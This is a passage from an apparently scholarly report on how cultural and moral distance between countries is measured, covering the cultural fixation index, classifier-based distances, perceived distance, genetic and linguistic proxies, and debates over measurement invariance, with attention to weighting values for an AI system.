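
Muthukrishna and colleagues merge answers because people in some societies readily choose the ends of a scale while people in others avoid them. Without merging, a difference in how people fill in questionnaires would look like a difference in what they believe. The researchers call their approach conservative and acknowledge a drawback. If people in two countries both lean liberal, but those in one are more liberal, the gap between them can vanish because the researchers can't tell it from a habit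 of answering more extremely.

That loss is greater for moral questions than for most others. Lera-Leri and colleagues' definition of a value system includes priorities among values, and surveys often record those priorities only through the difference between "very important" and "rather important". Two countries where 95 percent of people call religion important would be at distance zero on that question even if nearly everyone in one said "very" and nearly everyone in the other said "rather".

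Merging answers can also hide polarisation that CFST could otherwise detect. A ten-point scale has no middle answer. If a researcher splits it into 1–5 and 6–10, a country where half the people answer 5 and half answer 6 looks the same as one where half answer 1 and half answer 10.

Researchers who want a measure more focused on morality can compute CFST from a subset of the questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest, for example, a "family values" measure built from questions on respect for parents, parents' duties and the qualities children should learn. They used the overall average themselves because they had no theory that favoured any particular subset. A company setting weights for an AI system's moral standard would have a reason to choose one, since some questions, such as those on confidence in television, have little bearing on that standard.

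### Distances between countries

The published distances use answers from 170,247 people, collected in the survey waves of 2005–2009 and 2010–2014. The table shows a selection.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
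| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is the closest country to the United States and Egypt the furthest. Vietnam is the closest to China and Qatar the furthest, at 0.262. Much of this looks sensible. Japan is only about halfway along the scale of distance from the United States, although psychologists have used it for decades as the standard contrast.

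Every distance in the two lists is below 0.3. Muthukrishna and colleagues take this as consistent with earlier evidence that people in different cultures have more in common than not. The low numbers are weak support for that conclusion, though it may be right, because two countries can give entirely different answers to a question and still be only 0.33 apart on it. The largest possible distance is also small on questions where most people agree, however the answers are divided between the countries.

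The two columns can't replace a full table of distances between all countries. Japan and Sweden are equally far from the United States, but that doesn't determine how far they are from each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States, and also from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, more than the distance between the United States and Egypt. A weighting rule based on each country's average distance from all the others needs the distances for all 3,160 pairs of the 80 countries. A developer who used only distance from the United States would make Americans the standard against which everyone else is measured. Even switching to a culturally close country changes the result somewhat. Distances from the United States have a correlation of 0.94 with those from Canada and 0.83 with those from Great Britain.

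The accepted manuscript lists Uzbekistan as 0.150 from both the United States and China, with the same confidence interval, and gives the same figures for the distance between the United States and China. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, so the figures are worth checking before copying them.

The interviews behind these distances are now between 12 and 21 years old, and the gaps between countries on topics such as homosexuality and obedience have changed a lot since the 1980s. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated the distances from the United States with survey data up to the 2017 wave. It kept the older figures for countries missing from the newer data, so the updated set combines distances from different periods.

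### Regions within countries

Muthukrishna and colleagues also computed CFST between regions of the same country, using regions with at least 100 respondents. The average distance between two regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States.

Two Indian regions are therefore further apart, on average, than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093). This is partly a result of pooling. If 20 percent of people in one region approve of something and 80 percent do in another region of the same size, the national figure is 50 percent, the same as in a country where half the people approve everywhere. CFST between countries is computed from these pooled shares, so, like a comparison of averages, it tends to make a diverse country look close to other countries. Computing CFST between regions avoids this if the survey has enough respondents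 in each.

Small samples produce some distance by chance. With 100 people per region, two regions with identical views would be about 0.005 apart on average. This chance distance is small next to India's 0.11, but it could account for a good part of the American 0.01. Part of India's figure might also reflect the use of different questionnaire languages in different regions.

Groups smaller than a region can be just as distinct. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, about 49 norms that matter to herders, on subjects such as raiding, punishment and family life. CFST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people or between the Turkana's territorial sections, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the World Values Survey, because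 the questions were chosen for the setting and Beheim and Bell caution that the meaning of CFST doesn't carry over automatically from one set of traits to another. Still, they show that much of the variation in norms can lie between neighbours in one country. There are about 60,000 Rendille in Kenya, so a random national sample of 1,200 would include one or two of them, too few for any formula to give their culture weight.

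### How much the choice of questions matters

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how much CFST depends on the choice of questions. They dropped a percentage of the questions at random and recalculated every distance from the United States and from China, repeating this 10,000 times for each percentage. With half the questions dropped, the distances still correlated with the originals at 0.95 for the United States and 0.87 for China. The researchers suggest that the index is robust because cultural traits cluster, so the remaining questions carry much of the same information as the dropped ones.

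The order of countries seems fairly reliable, but individual distances are less so. Dropping half the questions changed them by 0.013 for the United States, which is half the distance between the United States and Canada, and by 0.026 for China. The published confidence intervals are much narrower than these changes. The interval for Japan and China runs from 0.114 to 0.122, but it accounts only for chance in who answered the survey, not for the choice of questions.

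The test also doesn't show what would happen if somebody kept only the questions on ethics, or added questions on caste and duties to parents, because a random half of the questionnaire covers roughly the same mix of topics as the whole.

### Why the distances break the triangle inequality

The distance from Sweden to the United States is 0.115, and the distance from the United States to Colombia is 0.102. Their sum, 0.217, is less than the direct distance from Sweden to Colombia, 0.261, so these distances violate the triangle inequality.

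CFST can violate the triangle inequality because it squares differences. If 20, 50 and 80 percent of people in three countries say yes to a question, the middle country is 0.10 from each of the others, but those two are 0.36 from each other. Arbisser and Rosenberg (2020) prove in *FST and the triangle inequality for biallelic markers* that FST never satisfies the inequality for a gene with two variants that differ in frequency across three populations. CFST often does satisfy it, because it averages over many questions and a country in the middle on one may be at the edge on another. For example, the distance from Sweden to Colombia is no greater than the sum of their distances from China. It is greater than the sum of their distances from the United States, presumably because Americans fall between Swedes and Colombians on many questions.

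Muthukrishna and colleagues drew their map of regions with a method that needs only the rank order of the distances, so the inequality doesn't matter there. It does matter for neighbour-joining, which they also suggest. This method groups countries into a tree in which the branches between two countries should add up to the distance between them. For Sweden, Colombia and the United States, the sums work only if the United States has a branch of length −0.022.

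A redundancy discount has a related problem. Suppose a developer treats countries less than 0.12 apart as near-duplicates, which makes the United States a near-duplicate of both Sweden and Colombia. If CFST were a metric, Sweden and Colombia would have to be less than 0.24 apart, as would any two near-duplicates of the same country. CFST does not guarantee this, so the United States could lose weight for resembling two countries that are very different from each other.

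Taking the square root of the index fixes the example, because the detour becomes 0.339 + 0.319 = 0.658, well above the direct distance of 0.511. For a yes/no question, the index is half of the triangular or Le Cam divergence, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows amounts to each group's chi-square distance from the average of the two groups. *On f-divergences between Cauchy distributions* (2021) states that the square root of this divergence is a metric, so the square root of the index is one too. The same holds for a whole survey of yes/no questions, because the square root of an average of squared metrics is also a metric.

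When a question has three or more possible answers, the distances can still violate the triangle inequality after the square root is taken. For example, three countries might split 90/10/0, 90/0/10 and 89/5.5/5.5 across three answers. The first two are 0.1644 apart, but their distances to the third add up to only 0.1637. The violation is small enough that a developer could probably tolerate it.

Taking the square root noticeably changes the size of the weights. On the raw index, Egypt is nine times as far from the United States as Canada is, but after taking the square root it is three times as far. The square root is also easier to interpret, at least for questions that divide people about evenly, where it equals the gap between the two countries' percentages. *Allele Frequency Difference AFD* recommends that geneticists use this gap directly in many analyses, partly because FST is insensitive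 when populations differ only weakly, as most do. For surveys, the equivalent would be the share of people in one country who would have to change their answer for the country to match the other, averaged across questions. This measure is a metric without any adjustment, and a citizen could understand it.

### Telling two countries apart with a classifier

Averaging over questions one at a time ignores how people combine their answers. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries, one where the people who believe in God are the same people who trust others, and one where nobody does both. The CFST distance between them is zero because each answer is equally common in both countries. *Effective number of different populations* makes the same criticism of FST in genetics, since populations can differ in their combinations of variants even if every variant is equally common in all of them.

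Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, measure distance with a method that can account for combinations of answers. They train a model to predict which of two countries a person comes from, given their survey answers, and use the share of correct predictions as the distance. If the two populations answered alike, the model would be right half the time.

They used the 2010–2014 wave, with 79,700 respondents in 60 countries and up to 189 questions. They merged the answers as Muthukrishna and colleagues did. For each pair of countries, they cut the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. They trained the model, a large set of small decision trees, on three-quarters of the people and tested it on the rest.

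The model was right 95.5 percent of the time on average for pairs that included the United States, and 97.8 percent for pairs that included China. It can be this accurate even though nearly all the variation measured by CFST lies within countries, because it combines small differences across many questions. If 45 percent of people in one country and 55 percent in another answered yes to each of 189 unrelated yes/no questions, CFST would be 0.01, and a good classifier could place about 92 percent of people correctly.

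The correlation between the two measures is 0.76 for distances from the United States and 0.63 for distances from China. Liew and colleagues see this as support for their method, but the correlations are modest for two measures that share most of their data and all of their coding. The measures also rank some countries very differently. On CFST, India is closer to the United States than Sweden is, but the classifier puts India among the furthest countries, with Haiti, Egypt and Rwanda. CFST puts Sweden further from China than Malaysia (0.156), while the classifier puts Sweden among the countries closest to China, and Malaysia furthest of all.

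Liew and colleagues can partly explain this, because their model shows which questions it relied on most. In comparisons with China, the most useful question was usually about religion: belief in God ranked first in 32 percent of them and the importance of religion in 27 percent. Malaysians are very religious and most Chinese are not, so one or two questions are nearly enough to tell them apart. In half of the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question was whether people had signed a petition. A question that separates two populations sharply can dominate the classifier's result, whereas in CFST it is one question among many. That is a drawback if the question concerns petitions, or if the difference comes from a bad translation. It could be an advantage if the question is whether a woman may choose her husband, because agreement about television arguably shouldn't dilute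 a disagreement of that kind.

In a second analysis, Liew and colleagues used only ten questions on personal values, such as the importance of being rich, of tradition and of caring for the environment. They kept the graded answers and measured each one relative to the person's own average, which reduces the effect of habitually high or low answers. The model distinguished Americans from Japanese with 73 percent accuracy, Americans from Chinese with 75 percent and Japanese from Chinese with 82 percent. Japan and China are therefore the most different pair on these questions. On CFST, the most different pair is the United States and China, while Japan and China are almost as close as the United States and Japan.

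One mathematical advantage of accuracy is that it can be converted into a distance that obeys the triangle inequality without a correction. For the best possible classifier and two groups of equal size, doubling the accuracy and subtracting one gives the total variation distance, which extends the gap in percentages to whole patterns of answers. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that this distance is the only measure in its family, apart from multiples of it, with that property.

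For weighting, though, accuracy varies too little between countries. All 59 countries compared with the United States fall between 89.8 and 99.3 percent, so weights proportional to accuracy would hardly differ from equal country weights. Adding more questions would push the figures closer to 100 percent, even if the differences in people's views stayed the same. A developer could widen the range, for instance by using the error rate, which is about 15 times as high for the country hardest to tell from the United States as for the easiest. But the weights would then depend mainly on how the developer chose to widen it.

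## Distances drawn from perception, personality, language and ancestry

Some measures of cultural distance use data other than people's answers to questions about values. Psychologists ask migrants how different two countries seem, or compare countries on personality scores and how strictly people enforce norms. Economists often use language or genetic ancestry as a stand-in for culture, partly because these data exist for countries that no survey has covered.

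### Asking people how different two countries are

Demes and Geeraert (2013), in *Measures Matter*, built a short scale of perceived cultural distance for people who have moved abroad. They took topics common to earlier questionnaires and asked 23 people who had lived abroad what differed and what they had to adapt to. Food came up 19 times and language 15.

On the finished scale, people rate twelve items from 1 (very similar) to 7 (very different): climate, natural environment, social environment, living conditions, practicalities such as transport, food, family life, social norms, values and beliefs, people, friends and language. Only the item on values and beliefs mentions what people think is right or wrong, and it also covers religion and politics. In a plain average, climate and natural environment together count twice as much as that item, so a Norwegian in Singapore could report a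 large distance mainly because of the heat.

The perceived-distance scale is meant to predict how hard people find a move. Demes and Geeraert tested it on 1,929 exchange students with an average age of just under 17. Students who perceived more distance found it harder to adapt (a correlation of −0.35 between distance and adaptation) and felt slightly more stress (0.19). The adaptation scale lists the same twelve topics as the distance scale, which probably strengthens the first correlation. The Thai translation worked less well than the others, and the researchers suspect that Thai students understood some items differently.

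The scale assumes that respondents know both countries, but Muthukrishna and colleagues object that people in one country may know little about the other. Migrants know more, but they aren't typical of either population. A full table of distances would also need people who know both countries in every pair, including pairs such as Rwanda and Vietnam, where few people have lived in both.

*Perceived versus Objective Cultural Distance* (2026) compares this scale with the cultural fixation index (CFST), which measures how much of the variation in survey answers lies between two populations. The researchers recruited 939 immigrants in the United States and assigned each one the CFST distance between their country of birth and the United States. The two measures correlated at 0.34. A very high correlation was unlikely because everyone from the same country had the same CFST distance.

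Perceived distance and CFST predicted culture shock about equally well, but weakly. An increase of one standard deviation in either distance was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more culture shock. Only perceived distance predicted homesickness and poorer psychological adaptation, and only CFST predicted worse physical health. Neither predicted depression or anxiety. Perceived distance may predict homesickness better because the causation is reversed, since someone who is struggling may conclude that the new country is very different from home.

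A good measure of cultural distance could still predict migrants' adjustment poorly, because adjustment may not simply get harder as distance grows. Genoni, Décieux and Murdock (2026), in *Is It All About the Costs?*, studied 3,368 recent German migrants in 34 countries and measured distance by differences in national values. Migrants adjusted best in countries at a moderate distance from Germany, possibly because people in more similar countries expect newcomers to know the rules already.

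People who see migrants as culturally different also tend to have negative attitudes towards them, and *When cultures clash* (Albada, Hansen and Otten, 2021) examines why. If a developer used the public's perceptions to set weights, a group's influence would depend partly on how much others dislike it. Weights that increase with distance would give a disliked group more influence, and weights that favour familiar cultures would give it less.

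### Personality and the strictness of norms

The psychologist Robert McCrae and 80 collaborators gathered personality data in 50 societies, with between 133 and 919 participants in each. Their 240-item questionnaire measures five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Muthukrishna and colleagues used such scores to measure distance as the gap between each country's score and the American or Chinese one. They checked how well these gaps and several other measures correlated with CFST. An asterisk in the table marks correlations unlikely to be due to chance.

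| Measure | Correlation with CFST from the United States | Correlation with CFST from China |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in extraversion | 0.48* | 0.00 |
| Gap in tightness (Gelfand) | 0.62* | 0.21 |
| Gap in looseness on moral questions (Uz) | 0.73* | 0.06 |
| Language, family trees | 0.14 | too few data |
| Language, word lists | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Genetic distance, all ethnic groups | 0.21 | 0.37* |
| Genetic distance, largest group only | 0.17 | 0.38* |
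| Geographic distance between capitals | 0.23* | 0.25* |
| Kogut–Singh index, four dimensions | 0.41* | 0.01 |

Of the five personality traits, only differences in extraversion correlate reliably with CFST from the United States, and none do with CFST from China. A low correlation doesn't prove that a measure is bad, because CFST is not the true distance. Even the Kogut–Singh index, which, like CFST, comes from surveys of attitudes, is practically uncorrelated with CFST from China.

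Tightness is how strictly a society enforces its norms. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues measure it with six questions. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* reports that researchers have validated these questions in 33 countries and later in 57. Respondents describe their society rather than their own values, saying, for example, whether their country has many norms that people are supposed to follow and whether others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour.

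Irem Uz instead inferred a country's looseness from how much its people's answers to the World Values Survey vary, assuming that people disagree more where society tolerates deviance. One version of Uz's index uses only attitudes to prostitution, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and suicide.

The two approaches correlate at only 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the version of Uz's index, which is lower than expected if they measure the same thing. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for just 9 percent of the variation in the other. They could differ in a country where half the people condemn divorce, half accept it, and each half shuns members who disagree with its position. Respondents would report strict norms, but Uz's index would class the country as loose. The opposite could happen where people agree about nearly everything without being forced to, since the index would class the country as tight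 even though respondents might not report strict norms.

Uz's index correlates strongly with CFST from the United States, but both are calculated from World Values Survey data. Muthukrishna and colleagues dropped obedience and creativity from their comparison for this reason, yet kept Uz's index. The formula for CFST probably also strengthens the correlation, because a given gap between two countries produces a larger CFST when people within each country mostly agree. Gelfand's questions avoid the overlap in data, but their correlation with CFST, 0.62, covers only 25 countries.

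Most of the psychological measures predict distance from the United States much better than distance from China. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Americans may really be psychological outliers, or Western researchers may have chosen to study traits that look unusual from a Western point of view. If the second is right, a distance built from these traits would reflect that point of view.

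### Language trees and word lists

Researchers commonly compute linguistic distance in two ways. One uses the family trees in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and counts languages as closer the more branches they share. The other compares words for basic meanings. The Automated Similarity Judgment Program does this with 40 words in each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, *Language distance and labor market integration of migrants* puts the distance at 0.13 for a Croatian speaker in Slovenia and 0.89 for a Burmese speaker in Norway.

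Both methods assume that cultures and languages split together. *Deep cultural ancestry and human development indicators across nation states* uses language trees because a people that divides in two gradually comes to speak two languages. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy* argues that language trees track cultural descent more reliably than genes do, and cites studies in which these trees predict religion, political complexity and rules of descent in traditional societies.

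Among modern countries, however, neither linguistic measure correlates reliably with CFST. Norwegian is fairly closely related to English and Finnish is unrelated to it, but Finland is much closer to the United States on CFST (0.072) than Norway is (0.124). Language is also too coarse a measure to separate Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. And people can change language while keeping much of their culture, as most of the Irish did.

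### Genetic distance

Genetic distance is the original fixation index, computed from gene variants instead of survey answers. To compare two countries, researchers match genetic samples to ethnic groups, then either weight the groups by their share of each country's population or use only the largest group in each. The variants are mostly neutral, meaning they have no known effect on behaviour. They differ more the longer two populations have lived apart, so they indicate how long ago the populations separated.

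The argument for using genetic distance as a measure of culture is that parents pass on habits and beliefs as well as genes, so populations that separated long ago have had more time to drift apart in both. This argument doesn't depend on genes causing values. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015) found that genetic distance correlates positively with differences in language, religion and average answers to the World Values Survey. They describe genetic distance as a summary of many traits passed from one generation to the next.

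Genetic distance also correlates positively with CFST, but only weakly. It explains at most about 14 percent of the variation in CFST from China and about 4 percent from the United States. Distance in kilometres explains about as much of the variation from the United States. Muthukrishna and colleagues call such low values problematic because economists often use genetic distance as a proxy for cultural distance. They cite earlier work arguing that it reflects geography rather than culture.

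A weak proxy can still help an economist find a pattern across thousands of pairs of countries, because many of the errors average out, which doesn't happen when the proxy is used to set a single country's weight.

Genetic distance can differ greatly from cultural distance, as it does for Hong Kong. Hong Kong's genetic distance is 0.00096 from China and 0.0396 from Great Britain, about 41 times as much. Muthukrishna and colleagues consider Hong Kong culturally similar to both, because Britain governed it for more than a century. Its cultural distance (CFST) is 0.085 from China and 0.090 from the United States, which is nearly the same even though Hong Kong shares much more of its ancestry with China.

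### How much ethnic groups differ within a country

Using ancestry as a proxy also assumes that people of the same descent share values that others don't. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) tested this within 76 countries in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, using survey answers and respondents' ethnic group or language. They found that ethnicity predicts values, but that people differ far more within ethnic groups than between them.

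In the 2015 working-paper version, Desmet and colleagues tested whether ethnicity helped predict the answer to each question in each country after accounting for age, sex, education and income. It did for 43 percent of the questions, when chance alone would have produced about 5 percent. The figure was 67 percent in South Asia and 17 percent in Latin America. But all these characteristics together explained only 4.1 percent of the variation in answers on average, compared with 2.7 percent without ethnicity.

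They then computed the fixation index between ethnic groups, which is the share of the variation in a country's answers that lies between its groups rather than within them. It averages 1.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent between countries. India has the highest share of any country in the study, but it is still below 7.4 percent. The average between ethnic groups ranges from 1 to 1.7 percent across types of question.

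Countries with more ethnic diversity don't tend to have more diverse values. Desmet and colleagues measured cultural diversity as the chance that two random people in a country answer a random survey question differently. Its correlation with ethnic diversity was −0.03. Egypt and Pakistan have many ethnic groups but fairly uniform answers, while Germany has few groups and varied answers.

Minorities could still differ widely from majorities despite the 1.2 percent figure, because the index weights each group by its size. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another say divorce can be justified. If the groups are equally large, 16 percent of the variation lies between them. If the second group is only 5 percent of the population, the figure falls to 3.5 percent, although the gap in opinion is still 40 points. This may partly explain why Handley and Mathew found much larger values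 between herding peoples in Kenya, though they also chose their questions to suit the setting.

In *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), Desmet and colleagues report that civil conflict becomes 17 percent more likely when the overlap between ethnicity and values rises by one standard deviation. Ethnic diversity by itself had no such effect. Developers would therefore be wrong to ignore even small differences between groups, but they have to measure those differences, because ethnicity is a poor guide to what a person values.

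### Which of these could help to weight values

Perceived distance is the most plausible candidate for weighting value systems, provided that the questions are about values rather than things like climate. It could capture differences that surveys miss, because someone who has lived among two peoples may notice that they interpret the same value differently. But the answers also depend on the person's prejudices and how well they have settled in. A developer could more safely use the answers to find pairs of countries whose survey distance looks wrong than to set the weights.

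Tightness measures how strictly a society enforces its norms, so two tight societies can enforce opposite rules. It matters more for the advice an AI system gives than for how the system weights values. A young woman who wants to marry against her parents' wishes may face harsher consequences in a tight society, and good advice would take that into account, but this is no reason to give her compatriots' values more or less weight. Personality is an even worse basis for weighting, since living in an unusually extraverted country doesn't entitle anyone's moral views to extra weight.

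A developer could use language to help recruit participants from small language groups that national surveys leave out. Using language to fill in missing data on values would be little better than guessing.

Ancestry is the least suitable of these measures because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. For the same reason, nobody can shift a genetic distance by answering strategically, and no mistranslation affects it. Australians and Pakistanis moved apart on the value of obedience in children within a few decades, far too fast for their genetic distance to reflect it. A redundancy discount based on genes would treat Hong Kong as a near-copy of mainland China, although the two are nearly twice as far apart on CFST as the United States and Britain. Ancestry weights for individuals would count two neighbours with identical views differently if their grandparents came from different places.

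## Tests of whether survey answers are comparable across countries

Any cultural distance computed from surveys is based on the assumption that the questions work the same way in each country, a condition called measurement invariance. When researchers use several questions to measure one attitude, they can test this assumption by checking whether the answers are related to each other in the same way in every country. The World Values Survey's best-known scales have mostly failed these tests, and researchers have argued for about a decade over how much that matters.

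### Three levels of invariance

The usual model, as Sokolov (2018) sets it out in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, treats an answer as the product of an attitude that nobody can observe directly. For person *i* in country *g* answering question *j*, it is

$$y_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Here *η* is the person's attitude and *ε* is random error. The loading *λ* is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept *τ* is the answer to expect from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

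- Configural invariance: the same questions go with the same attitude in every country, so no loading is close to zero anywhere.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so one unit of attitude means the same everywhere. Researchers can then compare, for example, how strongly the attitude goes with income.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too. Only then do equal average answers mean equal average attitudes.

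Comparing countries' averages on a scale, as the cultural map does, requires scalar invariance. People in countries A and B could have identical attitudes, yet B's average could be 1.5 points higher because its translators turned "justifiable" into something closer to "forgivable".

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Divorce | Abortion | Homosexuality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
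| Country B, error in the divorce question only | 6.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Country B, error in all three questions | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the error affects only the divorce question, a test can detect it, because the other two questions show no difference between the countries. But if it affects all three, and the loadings are equal, the data look the same as they would if people in B really were more permissive. The scale then passes the test despite a false difference of 1.5 points. *Comparative political science and measurement invariance* (2022), an editorial that favours testing, therefore calls invariance necessary but not sufficient, and recommends also asking people how they understood the questions.

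A single question can't be tested this way because there are no other questions to check it against. The cultural fixation index (CFST) treats each question separately, so it doesn't need a valid scale, but each question's errors directly affect the calculated distance.

### What the tests found

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the two dimensions of the cultural map and the two indices that Christian Welzel later built to revise them, secular values and emancipative values. They used all the survey's data from 1981 to 2014 and compared groups of culturally similar countries. They concluded, in a passage Sokolov quotes, that the orientations these measure are mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". But they thought Welzel might be getting closer to concepts that apply worldwide.

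Their test of emancipative values was rather limited. It covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and in three of those it included only one country. They also used a reduced version of the index, with eleven of its twelve questions and two of its four components.

Sokolov tested the full index in all ten zones. It has three questions for each component:

- Autonomy: whether people want children to learn independence and imagination, and don't name obedience.
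- Choice: how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- Equality: whether they reject the idea that men should come first in education, jobs and politics.
- Voice: whether they give priority to free speech and to people having more say in government, at work and in their communities.

When Sokolov pooled the answers from 99 countries surveyed between 1995 and 2014, the model fitted tolerably but not well. He then fitted it separately in each zone, using the 2010–2014 wave with every national sample weighted to 1,500 people. In every zone, at least one of the twelve questions had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically indistinguishable from zero. The index therefore failed even the test of configural invariance, and the pattern of loadings differed even among the three zones with the most developed countries. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev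 2016) describes a similar attempt in which the models produced no solution.

The choice component did much better. Its questions had high loadings in every zone, and it passed a looser test across all the survey's countries. The standard test requires loadings and intercepts to be identical in every country, while this one lets them vary slightly, typically by no more than about 0.2 either way. Sokolov recommends choice as the best available indicator of cross-national value differences linked to modernisation. This is useful for studying moral distance because the three choice questions ask people to judge acts.

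The result depends on how much variation counts as small. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021), a later article by Sokolov, reports simulations suggesting that researchers need stricter limits than they first thought to rank countries accurately. The three questions are also sensitive in many of the same places, so reluctance to answer honestly could shift the answers to all three together, like the mistranslation in the last row of the table.

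Only some AI researchers who use these data mention the problem. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares language models with European respondents, cites the warning by Alemán and Woods and uses questions from a different survey. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes the map's two dimensions as "extensively validated". Both positions are defensible because researchers disagree about what validation requires.

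### The case against the tests

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argue that the tests examine the wrong thing. They want to measure the values prevalent in a society, and they think national averages can show patterns that are weak or absent among individuals. Individual answers contain a lot of random error, which mostly cancels out when researchers average over a thousand people. On this view, weak correlations within a country are no reason to distrust strong ones between countries.

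Welzel and Inglehart also reject the model behind the tests. The equation above is reflective, meaning that a hidden attitude causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. They call their index formative, meaning that its parts define it. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol because people pay for all three, and those prices need not rise together. Similarly, a society could be more emancipated on sexual matters than on political voice, and its overall score would be the sum of its scores on each.

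On this view, an index should be judged by how well it predicts other things. Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures account for 60 to 80 percent of the differences between about 100 countries on several dozen indicators of development, cultural legacy and how well institutions work. They take this as a sign that the measures "tap something very real".

Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart (2021) added a mathematical argument, which *Against the Mainstream* (2023) restates. Survey scales have fixed ends, so a country's answers can't vary much if their average is near one end. On a scale from 1 to 10, the variance can reach 20.25 if the average is 5.5, but only 4.25 if it is 1.5, which is roughly Pakistan's average on abortion.

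Low variation weakens correlations even if everybody understands the questions in the same way. Suppose careless answering adds a variance of 1 to each of two questions. If real differences in attitude contribute a variance of 9 in one country and 0.5 in another, the answers correlate at 0.9 in the first and only 0.33 in the second. A researcher might conclude that the questions mean something different in the second country, when its people merely agree with each other more. The 2021 article therefore calls non-invariance an arithmetic artifact of differences in countries' averages, and adds that it doesn't make the index worse at predicting outside outcomes.

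### The replies

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) raise three objections in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. First, they find too little theoretical argument for treating the values as formative, and no discussion of how much harder a formative index is to validate. Second, they point out that factor-analytic methods for ordered answer categories can recover strong correlations between questions even when averages are close to the end of the scale. Third, they argue that a correlation with an outside outcome is informative only if the scores are already comparable, so it can't establish that they are.

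Sokolov had already used a method for ordered categories, and the index still failed. Low variation also doesn't explain why some loadings were negative, because it pulls loadings towards zero. The question format might explain the negative loadings, since people choose national goals from a short list and picking free speech leaves less room for other goals. The artifact is real, but it probably doesn't account for all of the failure.

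The objection about outside outcomes is more serious for a developer who wants to turn scores into weights. Averaging removes errors that differ randomly between individuals, but leaves errors that everybody in a country shares, such as those caused by a bad translation. Shared errors can strengthen the correlations between national averages if they push answers to several questions in the same direction. In a simulation, Sokolov found that shared errors could easily double these correlations. The effect was smaller with real data, where correcting the choice scores for measurement error weakened their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country from −0.50 to −0.44. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel's group that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but reject giving expected correlations priority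 over the tests.

An index can also correlate strongly with an outcome when some of its components contribute little. Sokolov compared the index of emancipative values with a measure of how democratic countries really are. The correlation was 0.83 for the whole index and 0.81 for choice alone, but only 0.58 for voice and 0.57 for autonomy. Choice and equality together explained 66 percent of the variation, almost as much as the full index (69 percent). Voice and autonomy therefore add almost nothing to the prediction, yet a distance computed from all four components would count a gap in autonomy as much as a gap in choice.

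Sokolov questions the formative reading with a thought experiment. If the next questionnaire left out one component, researchers would probably estimate countries' emancipative values from the other three and expect similar results. That would treat the components as interchangeable signs of one thing, which is the reflective reading. According to the 2022 editorial, surveys from a single point in time can't test the two readings against each other, so researchers have to choose between them on theoretical grounds. Sokolov does accept a formative measure in his later article, for authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy, such as the belief that military rule is an essential part of it.

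He suggests describing emancipative values instead as normative measurement, because the index measures how far a society's answers fall short of a liberal and equal ideal. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but an awkward basis for weights. Two countries can fall equally short, one on choice and the other on voice, and have a distance of zero. A developer who used the index would also have adopted a liberal standard before combining anyone's values.

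In *Against the Mainstream*, the 2023 rejoinder to both critiques, Welzel's side still argues that the tests are inconclusive where countries' averages differ widely, so a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. The critics have shown that the twelve questions don't measure one trait in the same way worldwide and that strong correlations don't fix this, but they haven't shown that the data are worthless.

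### Work since 2024

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer on whether a scale must pass an invariance test before researchers use it. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, want researchers to investigate why a scale fails the test instead of making a pass a condition of using it. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) examines attitudes to sexual emancipation and finds that differences between countries' factor solutions reflect "little more than imbalances" in how much answers vary within each country.

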